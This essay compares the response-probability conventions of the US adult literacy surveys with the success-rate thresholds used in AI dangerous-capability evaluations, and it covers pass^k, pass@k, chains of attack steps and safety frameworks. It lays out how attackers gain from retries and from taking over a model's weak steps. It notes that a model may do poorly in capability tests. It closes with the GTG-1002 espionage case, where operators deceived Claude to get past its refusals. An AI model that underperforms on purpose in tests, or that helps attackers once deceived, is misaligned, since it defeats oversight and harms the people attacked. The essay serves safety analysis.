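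P is the probability of success. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a person's ability can be above or below a task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and P is 1/2. The number a determines how steeply P rises as ability increases.

To find out how much ability a given response probability requires, divide the chance of success by the chance of failure, take the natural logarithm, and divide by a:

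ability − difficulty = ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

At 50% the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. At 80% the ratio is 4, so with a = 1 the person needs ln 4, or about 1.39 units, more ability than they would need for an even chance. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Required chance of success | Successes per failure | Ability needed above the task's difficulty (a = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
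| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 67% (two in three) | 2 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Reliability becomes harder to increase as it approaches 100%. Raising it from 50% to 80% takes 1.39 units of ability, while raising it from 80% to 99% takes another 3.21. No amount of ability brings the curve to 100%, so nobody would meet a definition that requires a person never to fail.

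The distances also depend on how steep the curve is. With a = 2, all the distances in the last column are half as large. If a task had an extremely steep curve, nearly everybody would either almost always succeed or almost always fail, and the choice of response probability would hardly matter. Test designers would like such tasks but don't get them. *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*, by Andrew Kolstad of the US National Center for Education Statistics, gives an example from a national literacy survey with 165 tasks and a scale from 0 to 500. Even the task with the steepest curve left everyone between about 250 and 350 points with a real chance of succeeding and a real chance of failing.

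On the survey's average reading task, the chance of success rose even more gradually with ability. A person needed 225 points for a 50% chance of success and 269 for an 80% chance. If the curve keeps its shape, a 99% chance would take about 370. METR fits the same kind of curve to AI models, using task length as a proxy for difficulty, so the choice of response probability has similar effects there.

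### The American literacy surveys

The survey in Kolstad's example is the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey, in which the US Department of Education tested a representative sample of 26,000 adults on everyday tasks, such as finding a fact in a news article or explaining a billing error in a letter. It reported the results in five levels. On the scale for understanding prose, 21% of adults were at the lowest level and 26% at the second lowest.

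The figures caused alarm. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005), people described the skills of adults at the two lowest levels as inadequate and too low for a well-paid job, although the survey was not designed to find out how much literacy a person needs. Yet most of those adults said that they could read and write English "well" or "very well".

They may have been overconfident, but in 1994 two researchers, Sticht and Armstrong, pointed to another possible explanation, that the survey had placed its tasks on the scale using a response probability of 80%. For example, the survey put the task of writing a letter about a mistake on a credit card bill at 280 points, in Level 3. The National Research Council calculates that the task would be at 264 with a response probability of 67% and at 246 with one of 50%, both in Level 2. By its estimate, 55% of the people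 in Level 2 could be expected to write the letter correctly, even though the survey had made it a Level 3 task.

Kolstad worked out what would have happened to the whole survey under other conventions. He left people's answers and scores alone. For each response probability he recalculated how difficult the tasks were, and moved the boundaries between the levels so that each level still contained the same kinds of task. These are the shares of American adults at each level of prose literacy, with rounded figures:

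| Response probability | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 27% | 32% | 18% | 3% |
| 65% | 13% | 19% | 30% | 26% | 12% |
| 50% | 9% | 13% | 24% | 30% | 24% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 62% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 65% reduces the share of adults in the two lowest levels from 47% to 32%. The survey represented 191 million adults, so roughly 29 million of them would have moved out of those levels with no change in their skills. At a 50% threshold, the top level includes eight times as many adults as at 80%.

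The rows for 80% and 65% are the fairest to compare, because Kolstad found that below about 60%, somewhat different features make a task hard, and the survey would have had to rewrite its descriptions of the levels. Changing from 80% to 65% still moves the boundaries by 23 to 28 points, about half the width of a level. The survey measured the population very precisely, with a standard error of 0.7 points for the national average, so the choice of percentage, which is a convention, mattered far more than sampling error. The survey's first report did not mention this convention when it showed where the tasks fell on the scale.

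The adult survey took its 80% figure from the national assessment of schoolchildren, partly to make its results comparable with those of a 1985 survey. Nobody seems to have chosen the figure with these consequences in mind. By 1992 the school assessment had lowered its own figure to 65%, so the United States was judging adults by a stricter standard than children. The school assessment's technical director, Eugene Johnson, admitted in a memo that 65% was "arbitrary" but defended it as a compromise. He argued that 80% would have put more of the best writing out of reach of nearly all pupils, while 50% would have meant describing pupils by what they had only an even chance of doing.

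Supporters of 80% also argued on principle that a person with only an even chance of success hasn't mastered a task. Kolstad accepts this but says it requires only a figure well above 50%, so 70%, 75% or 85% would do equally well. The argument for comparability also fails, because the convention affects only how results are reported, and anyone can report the old answers again under a different convention.

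For the next survey, in 2003, the Department of Education asked the National Research Council for new levels. The Council's committee settled on 67%. It found 80% too strict for the way people would use the results, and the experts it consulted found 50% hard to work with. However, the National Research Council says a licensing body should want more certainty than this that a candidate has mastered the subject. The committee also expected people in the health field to prefer 80%, since a patient who misreads medical instructions can come to harm.

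The 2003 survey, the National Assessment of Adult Literacy, also rescaled the 1992 results. The share of adults at the lowest prose level, now called "below basic", was 14% in both years. The committee had redrawn the levels as well as changing the response probability, so one can't attribute the whole difference from the original 21% to the new response probability. Kolstad's table is better evidence of how much the response probability matters.

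### The same description with different numbers

In July 2004, the committee tested with 42 specialists in adult education and literacy whether a good verbal description makes the choice of response probability less important. If everybody knows what "basic literacy" is, experts could adjust for whatever probability they are told to use.

The specialists received written descriptions of the levels. Someone with basic prose literacy, for example, "is able to read and locate information in brief, commonplace text". They also received a booklet of the 1992 tasks, arranged from easiest to hardest, and marked the point at which a person with basic literacy would no longer be likely to succeed. The instructions defined "likely" as 80% of the time for some groups, 67% for others and 50% for others.

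The specialists adjusted their marks too little for the different chances of success they were told to require, so the groups arrived at different boundaries. A specialist who needs an 80% chance of success should stop earlier in the booklet than one who needs only 50%, and if both judge the chances correctly, they should arrive at the same boundary. For basic prose literacy, the median mark was on the sixth task under both the 80% and the 67% instructions, and on the eighth under the 50% instructions. The resulting boundaries were 226 points at 80%, 211 at 67% and 205.5 at 50%. The National Research Council reports that such differences between boundaries were generally statistically significant, but differences between the positions of the marks generally weren't.

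Most of the specialists understood the idea, and in a questionnaire afterwards, 27 out of 37 correctly indicated which way they would have moved their marks under other instructions. They did not know how far to move them, understandably, since few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between a 67% and an 80% chance that a stranger can summarise an article.

This is a reason to doubt that a safety committee would apply a phrase like "able to provide meaningful assistance" consistently. The specialists were experienced, worked from the same description and discussed their decisions over three rounds, but the number in their instructions still affected the result. If a threshold gives no number, each committee member will supply one, perhaps without noticing.

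### What it takes to say that someone can't

A high response probability makes it safe to say that people who reach the cutoff can do a task, but very unsafe to say that people below it can't. In 1992, the boundary between the two lowest levels was 225 points, the score at which a person had about an 80% chance of success on typical Level 1 tasks. Someone with 224 points fell below the boundary but would still have succeeded at nearly four in five of these tasks, so it would be absurd to report that they couldn't do them.

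Kolstad therefore suggests that a survey meant to measure what people can't do might use a low response probability, such as 20%, so that only people with less than a one-in-five chance of success count as unable. By that standard, 5% of adults fall below the boundary for Level 1 tasks, compared with 20% by the usual standard. The 15% in between can't be relied on to either succeed or fail. As a check, Kolstad notes that about 4% of adults got no prose tasks right, which is close to his 5%.

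If a survey has to use one number for both kinds of claim, Kolstad sees some merit in 50%, because it balances the risk of wrongly saying "can" against the risk of wrongly saying "can't". A 50% threshold makes sense when both mistakes are about equally bad.

His point also applies to AI developers. A developer that defines a capability as reliable mastery and requires an 80% success rate may truthfully report that a model which succeeds 79% of the time "does not have" the capability. Most readers would take this to mean that the model fails at the task. The developer could avoid the problem by setting two thresholds and reporting that a model has the capability if it scores above the higher one, lacks it if it scores below the lower one, and has partial capability if it scores in between.

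### Where the comparison with models fails

A person who can do hard tasks can usually do easier ones, but this may not be true of a model. If a candidate can discuss pension reform in French, an examiner can safely assume that she can also count to ten. Literacy levels rely on this pattern when they place everyone on one scale. A model may solve a difficult mathematical problem and then make a mistake that most schoolchildren would avoid, so a single level is less informative about a model than about a person. A profile that allows a different level for each skill, like those of the European Framework, suits models better, though even "reading" and "speaking" may be too broad to reveal a model's gaps.

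Anna can also hold only one conversation at a time, and her time is limited. If a controller misunderstands her, she can't run the conversation again. A human interpreter who got one sentence in 20 right would be useless, but a user can give a model the same task thousands of times or run many copies at once. With a 5% chance of success, 60 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The user must then tell which attempt worked, which is easy for a program that either runs or doesn't but much harder for advice on a laboratory procedure.

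Repetition helps testers too. A typical adult in the 1992 survey did 11 prose tasks, which Kolstad says is too few to measure any one person's skill accurately. The survey could still describe the population as a whole. Testers with enough computing power can run a model on the same task as often as they like, so they can measure its success rate on that task far more precisely than anyone could measure Anna's.

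Language tests for pilots and tests for dangerous capabilities differ most in which mistake does the damage. Aviation authorities fear licensing a pilot who can't communicate, so they set a high standard and grade pilots by their weakest skill. With a dangerous capability, the worse mistake is to miss it in a model that has it, so concern for safety favours a lower bar for declaring that the model has it. Suppose a developer copied the ICAO rule and said that a model can help with an attack only if it is competent at every step. A model that was excellent at five steps and poor at the sixth would not trigger the safeguards, even if any moderately skilled attacker could do the sixth step without help.

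Candidates for a language certificate also usually want to pass, so they try their best, and examiners mainly have to guard against people who appear better than they are. In a test for dangerous capabilities, nobody involved wants the model to do well. The developer may face costs and delays if it does, and the model may have learned to refuse the requests in the test. A closer parallel would be a suspect who tells the police that he doesn't understand Russian. A competent investigator would talk about him in Russian while he was in the room and watch whether he reacted, rather than accept a low mark on a standard Russian exam as proof.

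## The case for requiring reliable mastery

Anna tells some stories well, but an ACTFL interviewer would not rate her Advanced until she could do so consistently. Under the reliable-mastery definition, models must meet a similar standard.

Most supporters of this standard want to know whether they can trust a model with a job. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate, in this case 50%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that 50% is a low bar and has no bearing on reliable performance. He pointed out that models still had much room to improve on the same tasks at 80% success, and even more at 95%.

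*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard from fields like aviation and nuclear power, where engineers expect a system to behave the same way every time. It studies agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It argues that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but nobody should let it work alone. Some companies seem to assume a similarly high standard when they define thresholds in terms of "fully" automating AI research.

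Marcus and Rabanser's team write about when to rely on a model, not when to put safeguards around it. Rabanser's team treats reliability as independent of capability, so by their definitions a highly capable model can be unreliable. Anyone who uses this work to defend a mastery threshold has to add the premise that a model must be dependable before it is dangerous.

### Picking the best of twenty attempts

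A single success may be luck or a memorised answer, and even a genuine one can mislead if somebody picked it from many attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and gave each model 20 attempts at every task. A simulated customer held back some facts until the model asked for them. An attempt succeeded only if the right records had changed by the end and no others had.

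Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, succeeded on 52% of its attempts. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% of them all 20 times. A company with a product to sell, or a campaigner who wanted to frighten people, could show genuine recordings of the model completing nearly nine tasks in ten.

### Success on every attempt

Testers have a measure for this kind of consistency, called pass^k, which is the chance that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then pass^k = p^k, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out. The confusingly similar pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For eight attempts:

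| Chance of success on one attempt | All eight succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.007% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 92% | over 99.99% |

To estimate pass^k, a tester takes every possible group of k attempts and calculates the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded. For example, if a model succeeds on six of eight attempts, both attempts succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so its pass^2 is about 54%.

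The formula p^k applies to a single task, so p should not be an average over many tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts in the test by Li and colleagues. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed about 0.03% of them on all 20 attempts. It actually completed 47.5% of them on all 20. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that pass^k often differs from p^k because attempts at the same task may not be independent. For example, several runs could fail together if they share an overloaded server.

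*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives results for eight independent runs on audit work. Here are some of them next to those from the office tasks:

| Test | Model | Average success on one attempt | Success on every attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office tasks, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Office tasks, 20 attempts | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Office tasks, 20 attempts | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
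| Audit tasks, 8 attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Audit tasks, 8 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Audit tasks, 8 attempts | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| Audit tasks, 8 attempts | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |

The last two models have the same average, but GLM-5.2 has mastered some of the audit tasks and Kimi K3 has mastered practically none. The choice of definition can even reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), two models had eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. The Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts. Claude Opus completed 17 at least once and six on all eight. Gemini therefore ranks higher if one success is enough, while Opus ranks higher if the model must succeed every time.

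To measure how consistency has changed over time, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each model five times on every task, and also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail on purpose. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, and on the research tasks it barely changed. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

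Part of this finding comes from how the researchers score consistency. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)^2, where p is the model's success rate. The score is 0 when the model succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore gets a lower consistency score, although most people would say it has become more capable. Success on every attempt is a better measure of mastery, since a model can't score well on it by failing.

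### Long chains of steps

Someone who breaks into a company's network or makes a biological weapon has to get many steps right in the right order. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the attempt, then the whole chain of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. This is the same formula as before, applied to steps instead of attempts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

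t = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table applies both formulas to an attack with 32 steps:

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps | Steps it can complete with an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.08% | 3 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 7 |
| 95% | 19% | 14 |
| 98% | 52% | 34 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time looks impressive when demonstrating any one step, but it would fail at the whole attack about 29 times in 30. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would succeed more often than not, although a test of single steps would show a difference of only eight percentage points between the two. Defenders of the mastery definition would therefore count only the second model as dangerous. Failure may also be hard to recover from, since an attacker who sets off an alarm at step 12 may not get to start again.

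Sinha and colleagues tested whether models make mistakes on long but easy tasks. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

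How quickly success falls also depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs on several kinds of task. Success fell fastest when the model had to edit a piece of text repeatedly, because one early wrong edit spoils everything after it. An attack in which each step builds on the last would be vulnerable to early errors in the same way.

### The cost of triggering early

Safeguards have drawbacks but no benefit if the model can't do the dangerous thing. Suppose a hypothetical model has 10 million users, of whom 100 want help with a weapon, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter would turn away about 100,000 people with honest questions, such as a nurse asking how a toxin affects the lungs. That may be justified if the model could have helped the 100, but not if its advice would have failed anyway.

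Safeguards inside the company also take staff and computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI added monitoring across its development process and put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason as its models neared the highest thresholds in its policy. It makes sense to save the most demanding measures for the most serious cases. Google DeepMind (2025) gave roughly this reason when it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance.

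False alarms can also make people ignore later ones. A household that hears the smoke alarm whenever someone makes toast may take out the battery. If a developer announces three times that its model has reached a dangerous level and nothing bad happens, legislators and customers may pay less attention the fourth time. But it's hard to tell a false alarm from a successful precaution, because nothing bad happens in either case. This makes the harm from early triggers hard to measure, and the argument relies more on common sense than on data about AI.

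### A result that is hard to dispute

Marcus could dismiss the 16-hour estimate because it was based on a success rate of only 50%. He couldn't have made that objection if the model had completed 99% of such tasks. A developer justifying an expensive delay to investors, or a regulator defending a decision in court, would much rather rely on a 99% success rate.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that success in every observed run does not establish a true success rate of 100%. A model with a true rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. A test that requires 20 successes out of 20 also misses many very good models, since a model with a true rate of 95% has only a 36% chance of passing.

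Critics can also raise the bar by asking for harder conditions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which are closer to real work. Asking for success on such tasks is reasonable if the threshold covers the whole domain. A demanding bar is hard to dispute once a model has met it, but being demanding also makes it easy to deny that a model has met it. There will always be some condition that nobody has tried yet, so a developer that wants to put off its safeguards can keep asking for one more test.

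### Do mistakes really add up?

The chain argument leaves out a model's ability to correct its own mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right on the first try 90% of the time and repairs four-fifths of its mistakes before they do any damage. Its effective success rate per step is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 98%, which raises its chance of completing 32 steps from 3.4% to 52%. A tester who measured only first-try accuracy on each step would still get 90%.

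*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study behind the original time horizons, notes that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while an older one tended to repeat failed actions. Sinha and colleagues found that a model was more likely to go wrong when they planted errors in the record of its earlier answers. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

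That was an artificial task, but models still struggle to recover from errors in more realistic ones. Li and colleagues attributed an average of 80% of each model's failures on their office tasks to trouble with tools, including cases where a lookup failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked. The figure was over 96% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, though these models failed less often than most of the others.

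The chain argument also assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every step, but Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the risk change and found that it fell as tasks went on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, had found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the data fairly well. Under that hypothesis, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Hamilton's result convinced Ord to withdraw the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

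For the same 50% horizon, falling risk makes a model more reliable on very long tasks but less reliable on short ones. With Hamilton's typical estimate for AI models, the 99% horizon in the example would be under a minute. METR uses a third curve, which fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR said it could not confidently measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%. A company that set its threshold at 99% would therefore struggle to tell from these data how close its model was to it.

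The risk may not decline during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a constant risk can produce the same curve if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, because the long tasks that a model completes would then mostly be the easier kind. Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations, since runs of the same task tend to agree if tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao cites a finding that in METR's data, all the runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's own estimates suggest that the risk doesn't decline during a task, but this result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and it is less clear in the newer data.

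These disputes affect estimates of how large the gap between occasional and reliable success is, but the gap does seem to exist. METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Zhao also cites an analysis that measured the task length at which a model had an even chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the model's ordinary 50% horizon.

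The weakest part of the case is the extra premise that a model must be dependable before it is dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their unreliability, because a person checks the output before using it. A criminal can also check a model's output, or try again. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, recommends a far lower bar. It defines a model's capability level as the difficulty at which its success rate drops to a preset figure, such as 10%.

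### Warning levels below the threshold

The chain arithmetic supports the mastery definition but also creates a problem for it. Suppose a model's success rate on each step starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month. Its chance of completing the 32-step attack is 3.4% at the start, 14% after four months, 52% after eight and 72% after nine. If the threshold is 70% and work on safeguards starts when the model passes it, safeguards that take a year to build will be ready a year later. The model would already have been completing a substantial share of attacks for several months before it passed the threshold.

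Defenders of a demanding bar can reply that developers should set a warning level below it, as Google DeepMind has done in several ways. In the first version of its framework, the company said it would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests, if a model reached the test thresholds before the safeguards were ready. Under version 2.0, it planned "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" to flag that a model might be reaching a critical level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes as capturing significant risks at a lower level of capability. According to a summary in the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches one gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

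OpenAI also has two levels. A model at the High level must have safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must have them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Even at the Critical level, the company doesn't wait for proof of mastery before acting. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI warned the public about its coming model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.

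A warning level gives developers time, but adopting one means accepting that they should sometimes act on partial success. If reaching the warning level brings strong safeguards, that level becomes the threshold that matters in practice, and someone still has to decide what success rate it requires. If it brings only planning and closer testing, false alarms cause little disruption and the main threshold keeps its purpose. But then the public can use a model that succeeds on, say, a quarter of attempts, with few safeguards in place. Accepting this means believing that such a model does little harm. Studies of reliability can't settle whether that is true, because they measure how often attempts fail and don't measure the damage when one succeeds.

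## The case for triggering on some real-world use

A model that completes a 32-step attack on 3.4% of attempts would be too unreliable for ordinary work, because somebody would have to check everything it did. It might still be useful to an attacker, who needs only one attempt to succeed. The attacker can try again after a failure, choose victims that suit the model's abilities, and personally do whatever the model does badly.

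The some-use definition is based on whether a model is useful to this attacker, so a model can count as having a capability even if nobody could rely on it for any particular job.

### One success in many attempts

The pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each of which succeeds with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the 3.4% model (3.43% before rounding), this chance rises quickly:

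| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 60 | 88% |
| 100 | 97% |

The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is about 29 for this model. If each attempt costs $20 in computing power, the attacker can expect to pay just under $600 for a success. With a model that succeeds 52% of the time he would pay about $38, but the difference is small if he hopes to steal $100,000.

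Defensive security researchers already use models this way. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, describes asking OpenAI's o3 to look for a flaw in the Linux operating system that he had already found by hand. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs. When he gave it nearly four times as much code, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but another report from those runs described a real flaw he hadn't known about. He estimated one useful report for every 50 useless ones, and still advised his colleagues to start using such models.

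Anthropic's researchers later did the same on a larger scale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced one critical flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the critical flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so a fair estimate of the discovery's cost is closer to the cost of the whole search.

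Some testers also score cyber tasks by the best of several attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 attempts per task for OpenAI's o3, 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 in a test of OpenAI's o1 by British and American government institutes. On tasks where a model's true success rate was 3.4% per attempt, these attempt counts would give scores of 34%, 65% and 29%. Anyone who compares such a score with a threshold therefore has to know how many attempts the model was given.

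The formula may even underestimate a determined attacker, because it assumes p stays the same across attempts. *COGNITION* (2025), a study of models that solve CAPTCHAs, applies it only to attackers who don't adapt between attempts. Wei and colleagues tested how much adapting could help, using a fairly small open model and the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end chip. The model could, for example, rewrite its own instructions after a failure or train on its own successes. With no outside help, its performance on puzzles from a high-school hacking contest rose by more than 40% relative to where it started. These puzzles are easy, and the gain against a well-defended network could be much smaller.

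### Choosing victims and filling gaps

A success rate for a whole attack doesn't show which steps a model is good at. Two models could both complete the 32 steps on 3.4% of attempts, and so get the same score when tested alone, but differ in how much they would help an experienced attacker. Suppose the first model gets every step right 90% of the time, while the second gets 30 of the steps right 98% of the time but the other two only 25% of the time (0.98^30 × 0.25^2 ≈ 3.4%). If the attacker took over two steps and always got them right, the attack would succeed 4% of the time with the first model and 55% of the time with the second, where he would take over the two weak steps.

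Attackers can also choose their targets. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about six weeks. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The victims had neglected basic precautions. The AI-generated plans mostly failed against better-defended systems, and the attacker couldn't fix them, so he moved on to easier victims. His overall success rate may well have been poor, but AWS thinks an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

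Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users now stand out by how well they orchestrate the work rather than by their technical skill. A test in which no competent user directs the model will not measure the effect of that orchestration.

### When trying again does not help

An attacker gains nothing from a success he can't recognise. Wei and colleagues point out that this is seldom a problem in cyberattacks, because the attacker either gets access or doesn't. But suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attacker relies on a check that accepts every real success and a share f of the failures. The first result the check accepts is then real with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). If p is 3.4% and f is 10%, that probability is 26%, and making more attempts doesn't raise it.

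Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in ordinary programming. They had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Weaker models produced more faulty programs that passed the basic tests, so some of them could not have matched a single attempt by a stronger model, however often they tried. When the researchers penalized each faulty program that passed the basic tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. If the penalty was high enough, it was better not to use the weaker model at all.

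Retrying also fails if the same gap in the model's knowledge stops every attempt. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Slightly modified versions of the agent then made eight more attempts at each of those 83 tasks and left 76 unsolved. The original agent had succeeded in about 20% of its runs. If its chance of success had been 20% on every task, it would have failed all eight runs on only about one task in six, rather than nearly two in three. Most of the 83 tasks were probably well beyond the agent, although eight failures do not prove that a task is impossible, since a model with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row.

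*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why averages are misleading here. On any single problem, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average chance across many problems falls much more slowly, because the model almost never succeeds on a few of them.

In an extreme case, a model would always break into 3.4% of networks and never into the others. An attacker who used it 60 times on one randomly chosen network would still have only a 3.4% chance of getting in, but if he tried once on each of 60 networks, he would have an 88% chance of getting into at least one. Gaps in the model's abilities therefore protect a particular ministry from spies better than they protect the public from a thief who will rob anyone.

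Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who, in 2026, found one method that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in four days. He also specifically wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but he tried more than a dozen ways to get it and all of them failed.

### The price of a failure

Even when successes are obvious and attempts are independent, a failure may put an end to the whole campaign. The police may arrest the attacker, or he may run out of money. Suppose each failure ends the campaign with probability d, and otherwise he tries again. Let S be his chance of ever succeeding. He succeeds at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) he fails but can carry on, and is then back where he started, so:

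S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

This has the same form as the formula for the faulty check, because an attacker who stops at a false success has also ended his campaign. The table compares the 3.4% model with one that succeeds 52% of the time, using unrounded rates:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Ever succeeds with the 3.4% model | Ever succeeds with the 52% model |
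| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 78% | 99% |
| 10% | 26% | 92% |
| 50% | 7% | 69% |

The unreliable model is almost as dangerous as the reliable one when failures rarely end the attacker's campaign, but when half of them do, the reliable model gives the attacker about ten times the chance of success. Each definition of capability therefore suits some cases, and the argument for a low bar is much stronger where d, the probability that a failure ends the campaign, is small.

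Remote cyberattackers can often try again after failing. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of his earlier attempts. He can study a copy of a program on his own computer undetected, as often as he likes. A live network may lock him out or alert its owners after a few mistakes, and Wei and colleagues treat such attacks as a single attempt. But he can practise on the copy first, and if one company locks him out, he can try another. He may also be in a different country from the police looking for him.

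Repeated attempts are harder in laboratory work than in cyberattacks. Each attempt uses up materials, may take weeks, and could injure the attacker or attract a supplier's attention. The attacker may also find it hard to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) notes that a model can give sophisticated laboratory guidance without being able to replace the materials and physical experiments. If each attempt took three months, the 29 attempts that the 3.4% model needs on average would take over seven years. A model with a low success rate is therefore probably less useful to an attacker here than in cyberattacks, though a success could do far more damage.

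An exact value of d would be unreliable. Victims don't notice every failed attack and may not report the ones they do notice, so failures that have no consequences for the attacker are the least likely to be recorded.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used its model Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, the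 operators deceived it about the purpose of the work.

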